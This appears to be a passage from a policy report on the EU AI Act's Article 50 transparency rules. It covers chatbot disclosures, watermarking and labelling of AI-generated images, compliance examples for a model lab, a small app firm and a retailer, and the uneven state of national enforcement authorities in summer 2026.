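The lab had the most obligations and the most control over how to meet them. By 2 August, it had to tell users of its chatbot that they were talking to an AI. By 2 December, it had to mark the text, images and audio its models generated as AI-made and provide a way to detect the marks. Because it trained its own models, it could build a watermark into the way they generated images. Rijsbosch and colleagues think this would make the mark harder to remove and reduce the work for every company that builds on the model.

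Suppose a firm with eight employees sells an app that turns customers' descriptions into pictures, using the lab's model through an API. The firm is the app's provider, so it must make sure the pictures carry a mark. It should first download some of its own pictures and test them. If the lab's mark is missing, the firm can look for an API setting that adds one, or add its own metadata and watermark after each picture arrives. It also needs to give people a way to check the pictures. A link to the lab's detector may be enough if the lab's watermark survives.

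If the app was on sale before 2 August, the firm also had until December. According to 高, the law firm Morgan Lewis advised providers relying on the extra time to record in writing why they qualified. For the firm in the example, that might mean keeping a copy of the app's first app store listing.

The third company is a furniture retailer with a chatbot on its website and an AI-generated family in its advertisements. If it rents the chatbot, it only needs to avoid hiding the supplier's notice. If it had the chatbot made and runs it under its own name, it is responsible for both the notice and the marks. The family looks real, so on the Commission's reading the pictures need a visible label from either the retailer or the agency that made them.

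The labels were due on 2 August, but the Commission exempts pictures that were public before that date, so the retailer could leave its July advertisements online unlabelled. It would be safer to label them before reusing them in an autumn campaign.

According to 高, Morgan Lewis advised deployers to work out which of their activities require a disclosure, who is responsible for it and what it should look like. It also advised them to ask their AI suppliers how they mark output and whether they are relying on the December date. A retailer that doesn't ask might find in October that its pictures carry no marks and not know whether its supplier is breaking the law.

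An AI notice takes little work. The company described in *Engaged AI Governance* needed about two hours to check and document its chat feature. Marking AI-generated content takes more. The watermarks that survive editing best also tend to need the most computing power, and a small firm may have to buy or build a detector. Rijsbosch and colleagues fear that small app developers will bear a disproportionate share of the burden, although the few companies that make the underlying models could do the work better. Their suggestions include treating the most advanced image models as models with systemic risk, or a ready-to-use API as an AI system. Both would shift more responsibility to the model makers. The second would stretch the Act's distinction between models and systems, since an API mostly serves other software and not the public.

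### Guidance 13 days before the deadline

The Commission adopted the guidelines on 20 July 2026, 13 days before Article 50 began to apply. The final Transparency Code had come out on 10 June, less than eight weeks before that date. Companies therefore had one week to consider both documents before the last day for joining the code's first list of signatories.

On its page about signing, the European Commission responded to the complaint that there was too little time by saying that the Act itself set the date. It added that existing systems had four more months to meet the marking requirement and that nobody had to mark or label old content.

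This answer is good enough for chatbot notices, because any company could add a line of text without reading the guidelines. It is also reasonable for marks on existing products, because drafts of the Code had been public since December 2025. However, a provider that relied on the March draft might have started building a publicly readable watermark that the final version didn't require.

The complaint is strongest for visible labels, because deployers got no extra time and the guidelines settled questions that many of them couldn't have answered from the Act alone, such as whether an invented person can be a deepfake. A retailer that had read "existing persons" literally had less than two weeks to find and label every realistic synthetic face in its new advertising. An authority that finds unlabelled advertisements from August would do well to consider this, especially if the retailer corrected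 them quickly.

### Which countries had an authority

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. The Future of Life Institute (2026) found that by 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that assess high-risk systems. Another 12 had designated one of the two, or had only a bill or an announcement. The remaining six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had designated neither.

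| Country | Position in summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Italy | A law has been in force since October 2025, with the National Cybersecurity Agency as market surveillance authority |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies share the work, and the government planned a central AI office by 2 August |
| Germany | The implementing law entered into force on 29 July, with a central role for the Federal Network Agency |
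| Poland | The lower house passed a bill in June that creates a new AI commission |
| Netherlands | A draft law from April would divide supervision among ten authorities |
| Austria | A service desk supported implementation, but no authority had been appointed by mid-June |
| Denmark | A 2025 law named authorities, but on 6 August none was yet responsible for the transparency rules |

Germany was the most important country to act late. Its law, which also sets out the fines, took effect four days before Article 50, Techkoll reports. Elsewhere, progress often depended on parliaments passing legislation. Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) surveyed 21 member states in June and listed ten with proposed laws that would designate authorities, define their powers and set penalties.

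The Future of Life Institute counts Denmark among the nine countries with both authorities, because a law from August 2025 designated the Agency for Digital Government and two others. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that the ministry responsible for digitalisation said in August 2026 that it was still working on designating authorities for the transparency rules. The previous government's bill had lapsed because of the March election. The 2025 law probably covers only the rules that applied at the time, such as the bans. If so, other countries among the nine may also lack designated authorities for the transparency rules.

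Other counts differ widely. The European Commission's list of national contact points had only eight countries in spring 2026, three of them with decisions still pending. The list was out of date, since Finland and Hungary had named authorities but weren't on it. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, counted 41 market surveillance authorities across 30 countries, three of them outside the EU, on 1 September. In the database behind that count, only Bulgaria and Iceland lack a defined structure, but it may include bodies that governments had planned and not yet appointed. It lists authorities for Austria, Belgium and Estonia, none of which had appointed one by mid-June.

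CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives the largest count and reports that every member state had notified its authorities to the Commission. Most of them are probably existing product and sector regulators. CMS counts these authorities for obligations other than the transparency rules, so the figure doesn't show how many are ready to enforce Article 50.

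The Act also requires designated authorities to have enough money, technical equipment and skilled staff, which none of these counts measures. A government can designate an existing telecoms regulator quickly, but the regulator still needs people who can test a watermark or judge whether an editor really reviewed an article.

### What happens where no authority is ready

Article 50 applies in every member state, even one without an authority to enforce it. But Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told B.T. that someone who finds an unlabelled deepfake in Denmark has no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry said that businesses couldn't postpone their own compliance until the next parliamentary year and should be able to expect guidance from an authority. Without one, a company unsure whether an advertisement needs a label has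 to rely on the Commission's guidelines or pay a lawyer.

The gap in national enforcement affects some products much more than others. The AI Office supervises AI labs' own chatbots and systems that form part of very large platforms, so enforcement against the most widely used generators doesn't have to wait for national parliaments to act. Enforcement for banks' chatbots, small firms' picture apps, retailers' advertisements and political parties' deepfakes depends on national authorities. A party that published an unlabelled deepfake in Denmark in August was unlikely to be investigated there.

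Such a party may be difficult to punish later. The Act leaves member states to set penalty rules for breaches of Article 50, within its maximums. If a country had no such rules when the party published its video, the party could use the same argument as the labs, that a fine can't be heavier than the penalty in force at the time. An authority could still act against a video that stays online unlabelled after the rules take effect, but the party might go unpunished for a deepfake that did its damage in the week before an election.

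The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a member state that fails to designate an authority. These procedures are usually slow, so pressure from local companies that want guidance may work faster.

Many of the companies that authorities need to check are also outside the EU. Of the 40 generators in the Maastricht audit that weren't hosted on Hugging Face, only four had a provider in an EU country. (Rijsbosch and colleagues count three, but their table also includes a company in Cyprus.) A national authority may find it hard to collect a fine from an app developer in Vietnam or Pakistan.

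A new authority with a handful of staff can at least find out which apps comply. Rijsbosch and colleagues published the tool they used to look for metadata and watermarks, and they needed only a couple of pictures from each generator. The authority could update the tool for newer watermarks, repeat the audit on the most popular apps in its country, and deal first with those that leave no mark.
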